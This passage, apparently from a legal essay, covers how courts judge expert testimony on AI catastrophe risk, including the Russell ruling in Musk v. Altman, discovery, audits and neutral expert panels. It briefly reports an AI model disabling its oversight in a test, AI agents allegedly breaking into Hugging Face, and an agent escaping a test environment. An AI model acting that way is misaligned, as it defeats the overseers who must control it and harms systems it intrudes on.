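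An AI expert could easily make the oncologist's mistake of leaving out obvious alternative explanations. If a model disables its oversight in a test, the expert might report only that it has a general tendency to resist control, even though it may instead have followed an instruction too literally or treated the exercise as fiction.

### California's test

State courts have their own rules of evidence, so the nonprofits suing AI developers in San Francisco have to satisfy California's. The leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, had earned a net profit of $101,000 in 1998. It sued the university for breaking a contract to test its new implant, and its expert estimated the lost profits at $200 million to more than $1 billion. He assumed that Sargon would have become a world leader because it was as innovative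 as the largest firms.

California's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's testimony. It held that a judge must exclude an expert opinion if it relies on material an expert could not reasonably use, if the material does not support it, or if it is speculative. The judge may check whether the expert's reasoning is logically sound but may not choose between two reasonable experts.

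*Sargon* is an awkward precedent for someone forecasting AI catastrophe, because the expert in that case also predicted an unprecedented outcome by assuming that something small would become enormous. A claimant's report should therefore show what current models can do and identify which further developments the forecast requires, with evidence for each, rather than simply assume that today's models will become superhuman.

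California also still applies a version of *Frye*, known as the *Kelly* test, to new scientific techniques. The test mainly covers methods that jurors might take to be infallible, and courts usually do not apply it to an expert's personal judgment, so a forecast would normally fall under *Sargon* alone. But an expert who claimed to detect a model's deception from its internal activity would probably have to pass *Kelly* too, because jurors might take that technique, like a lie detector, to be infallible.

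### Forecasting an event that has never happened

An expert cannot directly test a prediction of human extinction, but the committee's notes describe testability more broadly, as whether others can challenge a theory "in some objective sense". An expert can often divide a catastrophe into steps and test some of them, such as whether a model helps novices grow a virus or whether its safeguards withstand determined users. The expert then has to give a separate reason for believing each untested step. Testability is the most useful *Daubert* factor for AI because it helps the judge see how much of the forecast is open to challenge.

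The error rate is harder to supply. Someone who put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1% and someone who put it at 0.01% would both have expected the last three years to pass safely, so the absence of a catastrophe hardly helps a court choose between them. An expert can report how often a laboratory test gives a false alarm, or how well a forecasting method has done on questions with known answers. But neither figure is the error rate of the catastrophe forecast, and an expert who presents either as that rate risks having the testimony excluded.

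Peer review is slow enough that a reviewed paper may describe models that developers have already replaced. Much of the evidence on frontier AI comes from company reports and papers that no journal has reviewed. According to the committee's notes, an unpublished opinion may still be admissible, and one court admitted such an opinion because widely accepted scientific knowledge supported it. Publication doesn't guarantee that a court will admit a claimant's expert evidence either, because reviewers' approval of an experiment on today's models doesn't cover an expert's extrapolation to the models of 2030.

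Standards and controls are largely up to the expert. She can settle the protocol before running a test, keep every prompt and output, and have people who do not know the hypothesis grade the results. If she combines other people's forecasts, she can record how she chose the forecasters and what she asked them.

The *Daubert* factor concerns whether experts accept the method, so their disagreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is does not decide it. The Ninth Circuit has said that a method used by a "recognized minority" of scientists may be enough. Randomised trials and engineering fault analysis are widely accepted. The developer would do better to object that fault analysis was designed for machines with known parts, and an AI model has no comparable list of components that might fail. Under Rule 702, this is an objection to how the expert applied the method.

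A developer can also challenge the reliability of the expert's whole field. According to the committee's notes, general acceptance does little to show that an opinion is reliable if the field itself is unreliable, and the Supreme Court gave astrology as an example. Under the notes, judges should also consider whether the field is known to reach reliable results for the type of opinion offered. A claimant has little evidence of this for long-range forecasts of AI catastrophe but much stronger evidence for measurements of what a particular model does, which is one reason to build a case on measurements.

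### Stuart Russell's opinions in *Musk v. Altman*

A federal judge applied these rules to testimony on AI catastrophe in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. He claimed they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. His expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

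OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell. At a hearing on 13 March 2026, its lawyer did not dispute Russell's credentials but argued that his opinions were merely personal views, according to Local News Matters. The lawyer objected most to testimony about human extinction, saying that Russell had no scientific basis for putting the risk at 1 to 3% a year over ten years and that jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

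In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published widely on its safety. She considered each of his four opinions separately.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and transformative. | It was irrelevant to Musk's claims. | Admitted, because it related directly to Musk's theory of the case |
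| Without more investment and a better understanding of how to control it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction. | It was irrelevant to Musk's claims. | Admitted for the same reason |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks. | It rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. | Admitted, because he had long experience in the field and cited evidence of massive private investment |
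| If nobody addresses the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic. | It was speculative and unreliable. | Excluded |

Russell had not examined OpenAI's own safety practices, but the judge held that the jury could still use his opinions to decide whether the company had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. The ruling is consistent with a long-standing practice, preserved in the committee's notes, of letting an expert teach a jury general principles without applying them to the parties, as long as the testimony is reliable and fits the case.

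The judge excluded the fourth opinion for two reasons. First, an expert cannot be a "conduit" for hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements that a party offers as true. Russell had cited other people's probabilities of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that he did not adopt them as his own. Second, Rule 403 allows a court to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. She found this true of the opinion to the extent that it relied on unsupported probabilities.

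The same order admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, that looks at least as bold. He attributed 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI complained that he had used no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers let him testify because he had explained his four factors, why each was relevant and how they led to the range. The factors included Musk's share of the early funding and the stake that the founders had considered giving him in 2017. She accepted that unusual facts might need a new method, and held that the complaint about convenient factors affected the weight of his testimony, not its admissibility. Nobody could check either expert's figures against a past case, but Wazzan, unlike Russell, had worked out his own.

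### What the jury heard

On 30 April, with the jury out of the room, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked the judge to reconsider, telling her, "We all could die because of AI," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She still barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day, and remarked that Musk was building his own company in the same field.

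Russell testified on 4 May about dangers on a "societal scale", including very high unemployment, disinformation and AI tools that magnify the efforts of people with "evil intent", as Local News Matters reported. He called the problem of making AI safe "an unsolved scientific problem" and said that the race to build AGI could make safety secondary. On cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if his company Tesla was developing AGI. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he also covered discrimination and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, and that his fee was $5,000 an hour.

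Jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk himself, who told them on his first day of testimony that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Musk was describing his reasons for founding OpenAI, so his fear was relevant whether or not it was justified. But jurors may also have taken his statement as evidence that the danger was real.

The case ended on 18 May, when the jury found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not reach the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said that he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. An appeals court would have little reason to review the ruling on Russell, since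 his testimony about catastrophe would not affect when Musk should have sued.

In the order, Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to discuss the risks of AI and admitted his opinion that they are substantial. The case was about a charity, and she excluded one opinion because of how he had supported it. Developers will probably cite the order as a holding that AI catastrophe is too speculative for a courtroom, but the ruling is narrower than that. As a trial judge's ruling, it does not bind other judges, and it allowed the parties to ask for reconsideration if the other side raised the subject.

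### Whether the exclusion was right

Russell's own deposition, taken in December 2025, is the best argument for the ruling. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reprints an exchange in which a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. "I can't say where the other widely quoted risk estimates come from," he replied. He gave the example of the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 25% he took to be a best guess. OpenAI could not cross-examine Acemoglu, and cross-examining Russell would only have established that he did not know how Acemoglu had reached the figure, so the jury would have heard a frightening number without learning anything that helped to assess it.

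The number would also have added little to Musk's legitimate case. He needed to show that OpenAI had made charitable commitments and broken them for profit. Russell's other opinions already explained why safety mattered to the founders and how a race for profit could undermine it. Neither point depended on whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 25%.

But the judge's reasons do not justify excluding the entire opinion. As Russell summarised it, the fourth opinion was that risks could become catastrophic if they were not addressed, and it contained no percentage. She could have admitted that statement and barred the borrowed figures, since she found the opinion unfairly prejudicial only to the extent that it relied on them. Her distinction is also hard to apply, because a jury that may hear about malicious people with powerful AI tools can infer that the results might be catastrophic.

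Russell also made his own argument at the deposition. He said people would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million a year, and nothing the leading experts said suggested AI was anywhere near that safe. A risk of 1% a year would be a million times too high, so his conclusion would hold even if the experts were wildly wrong. This argument is better than reciting the percentages, but it still depends on them, and a large margin for error doesn't help if the estimates have no reliable basis.

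Some critics accused OpenAI of hypocrisy. Its motion called Russell a "prominent AI doomer", although Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports. Altman's signature doesn't make anyone's percentage reliable, but it does make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the possibility itself as an eccentric idea. (A claimant can often use a company's own statements against it without an expert.)

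The case for exclusion is also weaker because the jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected a verdict she thought fear had produced. On balance, she was right to exclude the percentages, especially in a dispute about a charity, but wrong to exclude the rest of the opinion. If AI safety were the issue on trial, the evidence would be far more valuable to the jury, and the objection about prejudice would be much weaker.

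### Writing a report that a judge can admit

Suppose that a claimant wants to prove that a model, here called Model M, increases the danger of a biological attack. A weak expert report might read:

> I have studied AI for thirty years. Leading figures in the field put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 25%. I share their concern. Unless the court acts, the consequences could be catastrophic.

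A judge would probably exclude this paragraph even if every word were true. The expert takes the figures from other people, "I share their concern" describes a feeling, and no reader could tell what evidence would change the expert's mind. The paragraph also contains nothing about Model M. The expert's thirty years of study are not enough, because Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on experience to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion.

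A stronger paragraph, with invented results, might read:

> The claimant asked me whether Model M helps people without laboratory training to grow a dangerous virus. I supervised a trial in which 60 such people attempted the main steps with a harmless virus. Of the 30 who could use Model M, 12 succeeded, compared with 3 of the 30 who had only a search engine. That is a difference of 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 51. If an attacker of similar skill obtained a dangerous strain and the equipment, I expect Model M would substantially improve his chances of growing it. A dangerous strain may be harder to grow, which could reduce the effect. I give no probability of an attack because I have no reliable evidence of how many people would attempt one. I would withdraw this opinion if a larger trial found little or no difference.

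The expert did her own analysis and describes her method in enough detail for the developer to repeat it. Her main conclusion is conditional, so she doesn't have to prove that an attacker will obtain a virus. The developer can still argue that 60 people are too few and that a harmless virus is a poor substitute for a dangerous one. Those arguments should affect the weight of her testimony rather than its admissibility, because she has disclosed both limits and kept her conclusion within them. Her testimony would be stronger if she had designed the trial before anyone hired her, since judges trust research more when it wasn't done for a lawsuit.

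The stronger paragraph also proves much less. The claimant still needs evidence of how many people might attempt an attack, perhaps from a former intelligence analyst, and of how many victims an attack would have, from an epidemiologist. Even if each witness is reliable, their combined testimony may leave a gap. In this example, someone still has to explain how an attacker would get the strain.

Sometimes the law will require a probability, such as to show that a risk is "significant". The expert should then calculate one herself, roughly as Wazzan did, by listing the factors, explaining the range for each and showing how they combine. She may use a survey of other experts as one factor. Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably would, though it limits what they may repeat to a jury. But she has to know how the surveyors obtained their answers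 and explain why she gives them any weight, which Russell could not do for the estimates he cited. It also helps to report how far the result moves when she changes the most doubtful assumption. If it moves from 0.01% to 5%, she should say that the evidence does not support a single figure.

### Judges without juries, and agencies

Rule 702 applies in a federal trial without a jury, but judges apply it more loosely there. A judge has to read a doubtful opinion to rule on it, so excluding it does not keep it from the person who decides the case. Many judges therefore hear the expert, allow cross-examination and decide at the end how much of the testimony is reliable. Unfair prejudice matters much less, because appeals courts assume that a judge can set aside a frightening number. The hearsay objection still applies, so a judge sitting alone could have heard Russell's fourth opinion and still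 ignored the percentages.

Judges can be frightened too, but a federal judge who tries a case without a jury has to set out the findings of fact and legal conclusions, whereas a jury usually gives no reasons. An appeals court can therefore see whether an unsupported figure influenced the judge's decision.

A judge alone would decide many requests to restrain AI developers, because parties who seek only an injunction generally have no right to a jury. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges rather than juries decide claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which the San Francisco nonprofits are likely to rely on. *Sargon* would still apply at their trial. At a preliminary injunction hearing, federal judges may consider even hearsay, because the parties have had little time to gather better evidence.

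Agencies have the most freedom to admit expert opinions. Even in a formal hearing, a federal agency is supposed to exclude only irrelevant or repetitive evidence, though its decision must rest on reliable and substantial evidence. Some courts have said that agencies should follow the spirit of *Daubert* even though the case does not bind them. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court held that an expert's refusal to hand over the private data behind her testimony did not automatically prevent an agency from relying on that testimony. The case was about a disability claim, but the same issue could arise with an AI evaluator who has promised a developer confidentiality.

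Under the two draft federal laws on stopping dangerous models, whether a court or the Commerce Department decides would therefore also affect the evidence. The department's experts would normally have to satisfy Rule 702 in court under the Anthropic draft. They probably would not have to at the department's own hearing under the FRONTIER Act, so the developer could not keep their opinions out and would have to attack their reasoning instead.

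## Obtaining evidence from AI companies and neutral experts

An outside expert can test a model that is already on the market, as in the Model M example, but the companies hold most of the other evidence about frontier AI. They have test results for unreleased models, incident logs and their staff's forecasts of what the next model will be able to do. A claimant who bears the burden of proof will lose if she can't get enough of this material.

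Even the developers may learn of an incident late. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which opened the San Francisco nonprofits' case, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that several developers were later investigating thousands of similar events. Its examples come from press reports because plaintiffs at that stage have no right to see a company's logs.

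### Discovery

Discovery is the stage before trial when each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. In federal court, these demands must be relevant and proportionate to the case. A request for everything a company has written about safety will probably fail, but a request for every biological test of Model M, including any the published report left out, has a good chance of succeeding. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also lets a party test the other side's property and electronic data, so a claimant could ask to have her expert test an unreleased model.

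Internal emails may be as valuable as test results. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing.

A developer will object that its files contain trade secrets, but that objection seldom keeps them out of a case altogether. Dellefave (2026), a litigator writing about evidence that AI systems generate, lists the usual solutions: sealed records, protective orders and private review by the judge. A protective order might allow only the other side's lawyers and named experts to read a document. Some AI test reports also describe how to grow a pathogen or get past a safeguard, so a judge might require the experts to read them on an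 offline computer and take no copies.

Timing is a bigger problem. Discovery takes months, but a claimant who wants a preliminary injunction has to ask for it early. Under *Clapper*, a federal judge may also dismiss her case for lack of standing before she has seen the files that might have shown that she has standing.

### Regulators and auditors

An agency with subpoena power can demand evidence without first suing anyone. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The European Commission can demand a model's documentation from its provider, and can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough. American officials have fewer powers of this kind. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump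 revoked it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026).

State laws fill part of the gap by requiring incident reports. From January 2027, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. A report can prove what a company knew and when, but the company decides whether an event is critical, and it can't report one it hasn't noticed. California exempts these reports from public records requests, so a claimant there would have to ask the developer for a copy in discovery.

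Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines the developer's internal controls and compliance with the act. A developer that wrote a weak safety framework and followed it might therefore pass, so passing the audit does not prove that a model is safe.

The rules on independence are reasonably strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the public gets only a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, though the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. A litigant could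 request the full version in discovery and might see more than the state does.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised audits sooner in the White House accord of September 2026, which is under 400 words long according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that they later agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

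People in the audit business have criticised these terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and might profit from stricter rules, but they are right that the word "audit" guarantees very little here. A court that receives one of these reports should find out what the auditor tested and what the company declined to show.

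### When the evidence is missing

A federal judge can punish a party that disobeys a discovery order by treating the disputed fact as proved. If a company has lost electronic records it should have kept, the judge can presume they were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Under California's more flexible Evidence Code, the judge or jury can consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence, and should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced something stronger.

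A company's refusal to disclose a test result is weaker evidence that the result was bad if companies with good results would often refuse too. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that an undisclosed test of a model went badly. If 90% of companies with a bad result would withhold it, and 60% of those with a good result would withhold it to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance only to 27%. Now suppose the judge first offers a protective order so strict that only 10% of companies with a good result would still refuse, while 90% of those with a bad result would. A refusal then raises the chance to 69%. A judge should therefore address trade secret concerns before drawing any inference from a refusal.

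A test that the company never ran is harder to assess, because nobody knows what the result would have been. Its absence does not show that the model is dangerous, and an agency bound by the Benzene case could not find a significant risk on that basis alone. But a company that has not looked for a danger can't use the lack of evidence as a sign of safety. If a statute required the test, the omission is also a violation.

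In 1997 the American law professor Margaret Berger proposed that companies that failed to research the dangers of their products should be liable to the people they had exposed, even without proof that the product had caused their illnesses. She argued that requiring this proof rewarded ignorance, because a company that did no research created no evidence against itself. The objection to her proposal is that a careless company would pay for illnesses it did not cause. For AI, a legislature could get most of the proposal's benefit by requiring developers to run specified tests and keep the results.

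### A company's own warnings

AI executives have said alarming things about their own products for years. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's statement is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against that party. The rule also covers statements that a party's employees made during their employment about matters within the scope of their jobs. Courts don't require first-hand knowledge for such statements or apply the usual limits on opinion. Stuart Russell could not relay other people's percentage estimates of the risk in *Musk v. Altman*, but a plaintiff suing Anthropic could offer its chief executive's own estimate, though Anthropic could object that it is unfairly prejudicial.

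California's rule is narrower and covers an employee's statement only if the company authorised that person to speak for it on the subject. A chief executive will usually qualify, but an engineer who emailed a colleague may not. The plaintiff would then need another basis for admitting the email, such as offering it only to show that the company had received a warning.

Some of the best-known quotations in the nonprofits' complaint may fail these tests. It cites a February 2015 blog post in which Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But the plaintiffs are suing OpenAI rather than Altman, and OpenAI did not exist until that December. Elon Musk was running SpaceX when he compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, but SpaceX was then a rocket company with little or no AI business. The plaintiffs also took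 several statements from news articles, which are hearsay if offered to prove what someone said. To prove those statements, the plaintiffs would need a recording or the speaker's confirmation under oath.

Getting a statement admitted is easier than deciding what it proves. The complaint reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. This is good evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, and it would be awkward for the company to argue that no informed person does, but it is poor evidence that the probability is 25%. Amodei's phrase does not identify an event or a date. It also covers AI from all developers, so it does not show how much risk a court would remove by stopping one Anthropic model. The plaintiffs could ask him under oath how he reached the figure. Courts often protect senior executives from such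 questioning unless they have unique personal knowledge, but only Amodei can explain his own estimate.

The complaint also quotes Anthropic's amended share prospectus, filed in November 2026, as warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover, but the warning gives no estimate of probability. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect the company from investors who might later say they weren't warned, so they tend to include every danger they can think of. Factual statements in a prospectus deserve more weight, because investors can sue the company over a material falsehood even if it was an honest mistake. The Ninth Circuit has also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as only possible after it has happened. A claimant should therefore compare sentences about what AI agents "may" do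 with the company's incident logs.

A published safety report is usually better evidence than either, since it describes particular tests that other people can criticise. In Illinois, large developers will have to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main weakness of these reports is that the company chose the tests. The hearsay rule also helps the claimant here. A developer that offers its own report as proof of safety is not offering an opponent's statement, so it will generally need a witness who worked on the tests and can answer questions about them. But if a claimant quotes one frightening sentence from the report, the developer will probably insist that the court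 read the surrounding pages.

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to minimise it. Saying that a product could end the world can make it sound valuable to investors, and warnings may encourage rules that established firms can afford more easily than their rivals. But a company about to release a model wants to reassure customers and avoid liability. The most credible statements are those that go against the speaker's interests, such as an engineer's internal message that a profitable release should wait. Altman had no AI company to promote when he wrote his 2015 post, so it is one of the statements least likely to have had a commercial motive, but it is also the one OpenAI can most easily keep out of evidence.

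### Experts who work for the court

Rule 706 allows a federal judge to appoint a neutral expert. The parties can suggest names, and the expert must agree to serve. The judge must explain the expert's duties in writing or at a conference with the parties. The expert reports any findings to both sides, and either side may question the expert before trial and during cross-examination at trial. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares the judge sets. The parties can still call their own experts. California judges have a similar power under section 730 of the state's Evidence Code.

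A technical adviser, by contrast, helps the judge understand the evidence and usually does not testify, so the parties may never learn which advice decided the case. A federal appeals court said in 1988 that such appointments should be "hen's teeth rare". Appointing an adviser is easier to defend if the judge puts the instructions in writing and lets the parties respond to the advice, particularly on a subject like AI risk, where experts are divided.

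A cheaper option is to question the parties' experts together, a practice that Australian courts developed. The experts first write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then testify together as the judge goes through the disagreements, and they can question each other. This suits AI disputes in which both experts accept a test result but disagree about what it implies for later models. The risk is that the judge may favor an expert for speaking more confidently.

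From 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, argued for a new institution, soon known as the "science court", to settle the factual part of technical controversies. Scientists on each side would state their factual claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges, who would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. The judges would publish what they considered established and what remained uncertain, and would leave policy to elected officials. A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment in 1976, but the government never set up a permanent court.

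Critics replied that facts and values cannot be fully separated, because someone has to choose the questions and decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. They also feared that an official verdict would discourage dissent in a field where the majority might be wrong. These objections apply strongly to a question such as "Is frontier AI safe?" but much less to "Did Model M help novices to grow this virus?" A court can put the second question to a neutral expert without creating a new institution.

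### The breast implant panel

The main test of a neutral panel came in the 1990s, after thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that silicone had given them connective tissue and immune diseases. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who handled the pre-trial work for about 27,000 federal cases, appointed the panel. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the federal courts' research agency, the Federal Judicial Center, examines how it worked.

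A manufacturer had suggested a panel in 1994, and Pointer had refused because of the expense and the pace of the science. Two years later the plaintiffs asked for one. Judges in Oregon and New York were starting to appoint their own experts, and the plaintiffs' lawyers feared that a series of local rulings would keep their evidence from juries. The manufacturers now objected, but Pointer went ahead.

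He appointed six people to find the members, including Margaret Berger, who chaired the group. They spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months. They ruled out anyone who had studied the implants, had taken a public position on them, or had significant ties to the manufacturers. One candidate said by phone that he had no conflicts, then declined to sign the written form after revealing that he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee. The four scientists chosen, all of whom had at first declined, were an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist.

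Pointer asked the experts to review existing research, without doing any of their own, and say whether it gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that the implants caused or worsened certain diseases. He also asked whether other qualified people could disagree with them and still be within the range of legitimate opinion in their profession.

The recruiters told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year. The panel members started in autumn 1996, reported in November 1998 and gave videotaped testimony in April 1999. The parties sent them more than 2,000 documents. The panel cost about $940,000, and its members' lawyers cost at least another $1.16 million. Most members thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines.

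All four found no reliable scientific basis for saying that the implants caused the diseases. Other independent reviews reached similar conclusions. Pointer said that cases kept settling at about the same rate but for less money, because the claims about systemic disease had lost their value. Judges elsewhere cited the report when excluding plaintiffs' experts. The videotapes, which Pointer had considered the main product, were still with the editors in March 2001, when few cases remained to use them in.

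The losing side had some fair complaints. While serving on the panel, one member asked a manufacturer to help fund an unrelated conference. Pointer found the member's work unbiased and blamed his own unclear instructions, but he let the plaintiffs' lawyers cross-examine at length about the request. A more serious complaint, made by one plaintiffs' lawyer, was that Pointer had told the members to use the standard of proof of their own fields, which requires more certainty than "more likely than not". A panel using that stricter standard can answer "not proved" on evidence that would win a civil case.

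Judge Robert Jones in Oregon got advice much faster. He appointed four technical advisers for about 70 cases, and they finished in four months. The work cost $76,000, including pay for the person who recruited them. Jones let the lawyers question the advisers about their reports, then excluded the plaintiffs' evidence of systemic disease. But the lawyers had little say in choosing the advisers, and the advisers complained of too little time and unclear instructions. The epidemiologist among the advisers generally thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had reasoned in an accepted way, but Jones found their testimony unreliable and excluded it.

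### Choosing a panel on AI risk

Pointer's screening rules would disqualify most of the people who know frontier AI best. Many of them work for the developers, used to work for them and still own shares, or depend on them for research money or access to models. Many of the others have signed open letters or published estimates of the danger. Jones had the same problem on a smaller scale. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had endorsed a newspaper article saying that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, so he had to recruit one from Seattle.

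For many questions the court does not need an AI specialist. A virologist and a statistician who runs clinical trials could assess whether Model M helps novices, and a security engineer could assess whether an agent had broken out of its test environment. Scientists with no public position on AI are much easier to find in those fields. These scientists would need time to learn how the models work, but the parties' experts could teach them in joint sessions. One defence lawyer in the implant litigation said the parties' experts were more candid in front of scientific peers and made admissions they would not normally have made in discovery.

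A loss-of-control claim is harder to assess, because the main question is how future models will behave, and outsiders can't answer that without relying on someone in the field. A judge could let each side nominate one specialist, have those two choose a third, and require all three to disclose their funding and public statements. The panel might well split, but its report would still be useful if the members had to identify the evidence that divides them and say what result would change their minds. A unanimous report from three people the judge had picked because they shared a view would be less useful.

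Candidates should disclose on the screening form any shares in AI companies, promised jobs, free computing power and grants, including grants from donors who want to slow AI down. Government testers, such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, are obvious candidates because they have examined unreleased models without working for the developers. But they depend on the developers' cooperation for access, so a judge should ask whether they could lose that access by writing an unwelcome report. The judge could also ask the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to send the invitations. One of Pointer's recruiters thought some scientists would have been more willing to accept if the request had come from the Academies' research council, because they saw little prestige in working for a court.

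An AI panel would also need different instructions. The implant panel could read published studies of women who already had implants, so its failure to find a link was meaningful. If an AI panel found "no reliable basis" for expecting a catastrophe, that might mean only that nobody had run the right experiment. The judge should ask the panel whether existing tests would have detected the danger if it were real, and let it request unpublished results and new tests from the developer under a protective order. The judge should also tell the panel which standard of proof to use. A two-year inquiry would describe models that developers had already replaced, so the panel should aim for Jones's four months, while keeping Pointer's written questions and the lawyers' right to cross-examine.

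## Judging incidents, forecasts and probability estimates

Once the logs, test results and company warnings are in evidence, a judge or agency must decide what they prove about the probability of a catastrophe. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the decision rests on other kinds of evidence, each of which is incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
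|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | Which safeguards failed in practice | How close the failure came to a catastrophe |
| Controlled model tests | What a model can do, and how often it misbehaves under stated conditions | How often those conditions will arise, and what the next model will do |
| Surveys and forecasts | What informed people believe, and how well they have predicted other events | Whether they are right about an event with no precedent |
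| Theoretical argument | How a catastrophe could happen, and what to look for | How likely it is |

A claimant will usually need several kinds of evidence together. A theory can explain how the catastrophe could happen, and tests and incidents can support particular steps in that explanation. Experts may then have to estimate the likelihood of the steps that nobody has measured.

### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

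The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a well-developed method for estimating the risk of a rare accident from events that stopped short of one. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the method to a committee's 1978 recommendation that the agency make more use of operating experience. The inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident made a similar recommendation. The NRC then began to analyse "precursors", events that could have damaged a reactor core if a few more things had gone wrong.

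Nuclear plant operators must report certain failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory screen out about 85% of the reports. If a simple check doesn't rule out a remaining event, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant that contains the combinations of failures that would damage the core and the probability of each failure. The analyst changes the model to match the event, marking the broken equipment as failed, and recalculates. The result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, given how far it had already gone. An event counts as a precursor if this probability reaches about one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it reaches one in a thousand. The operator has 30 days to comment on the analysis.

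In February 1996, for example, a transformer at the Catawba plant in South Carolina shorted out during a storm and cut off the outside power supply. A breaker then failed to close, so a backup generator that had started could not feed its circuit for almost two and a half hours. The core was unharmed, but the NRC estimated that the chance of core damage had been 2 in 1,000. Its estimate was 6 in 1,000 for a set of faults discovered in 2002 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, including damage to the reactor vessel head.

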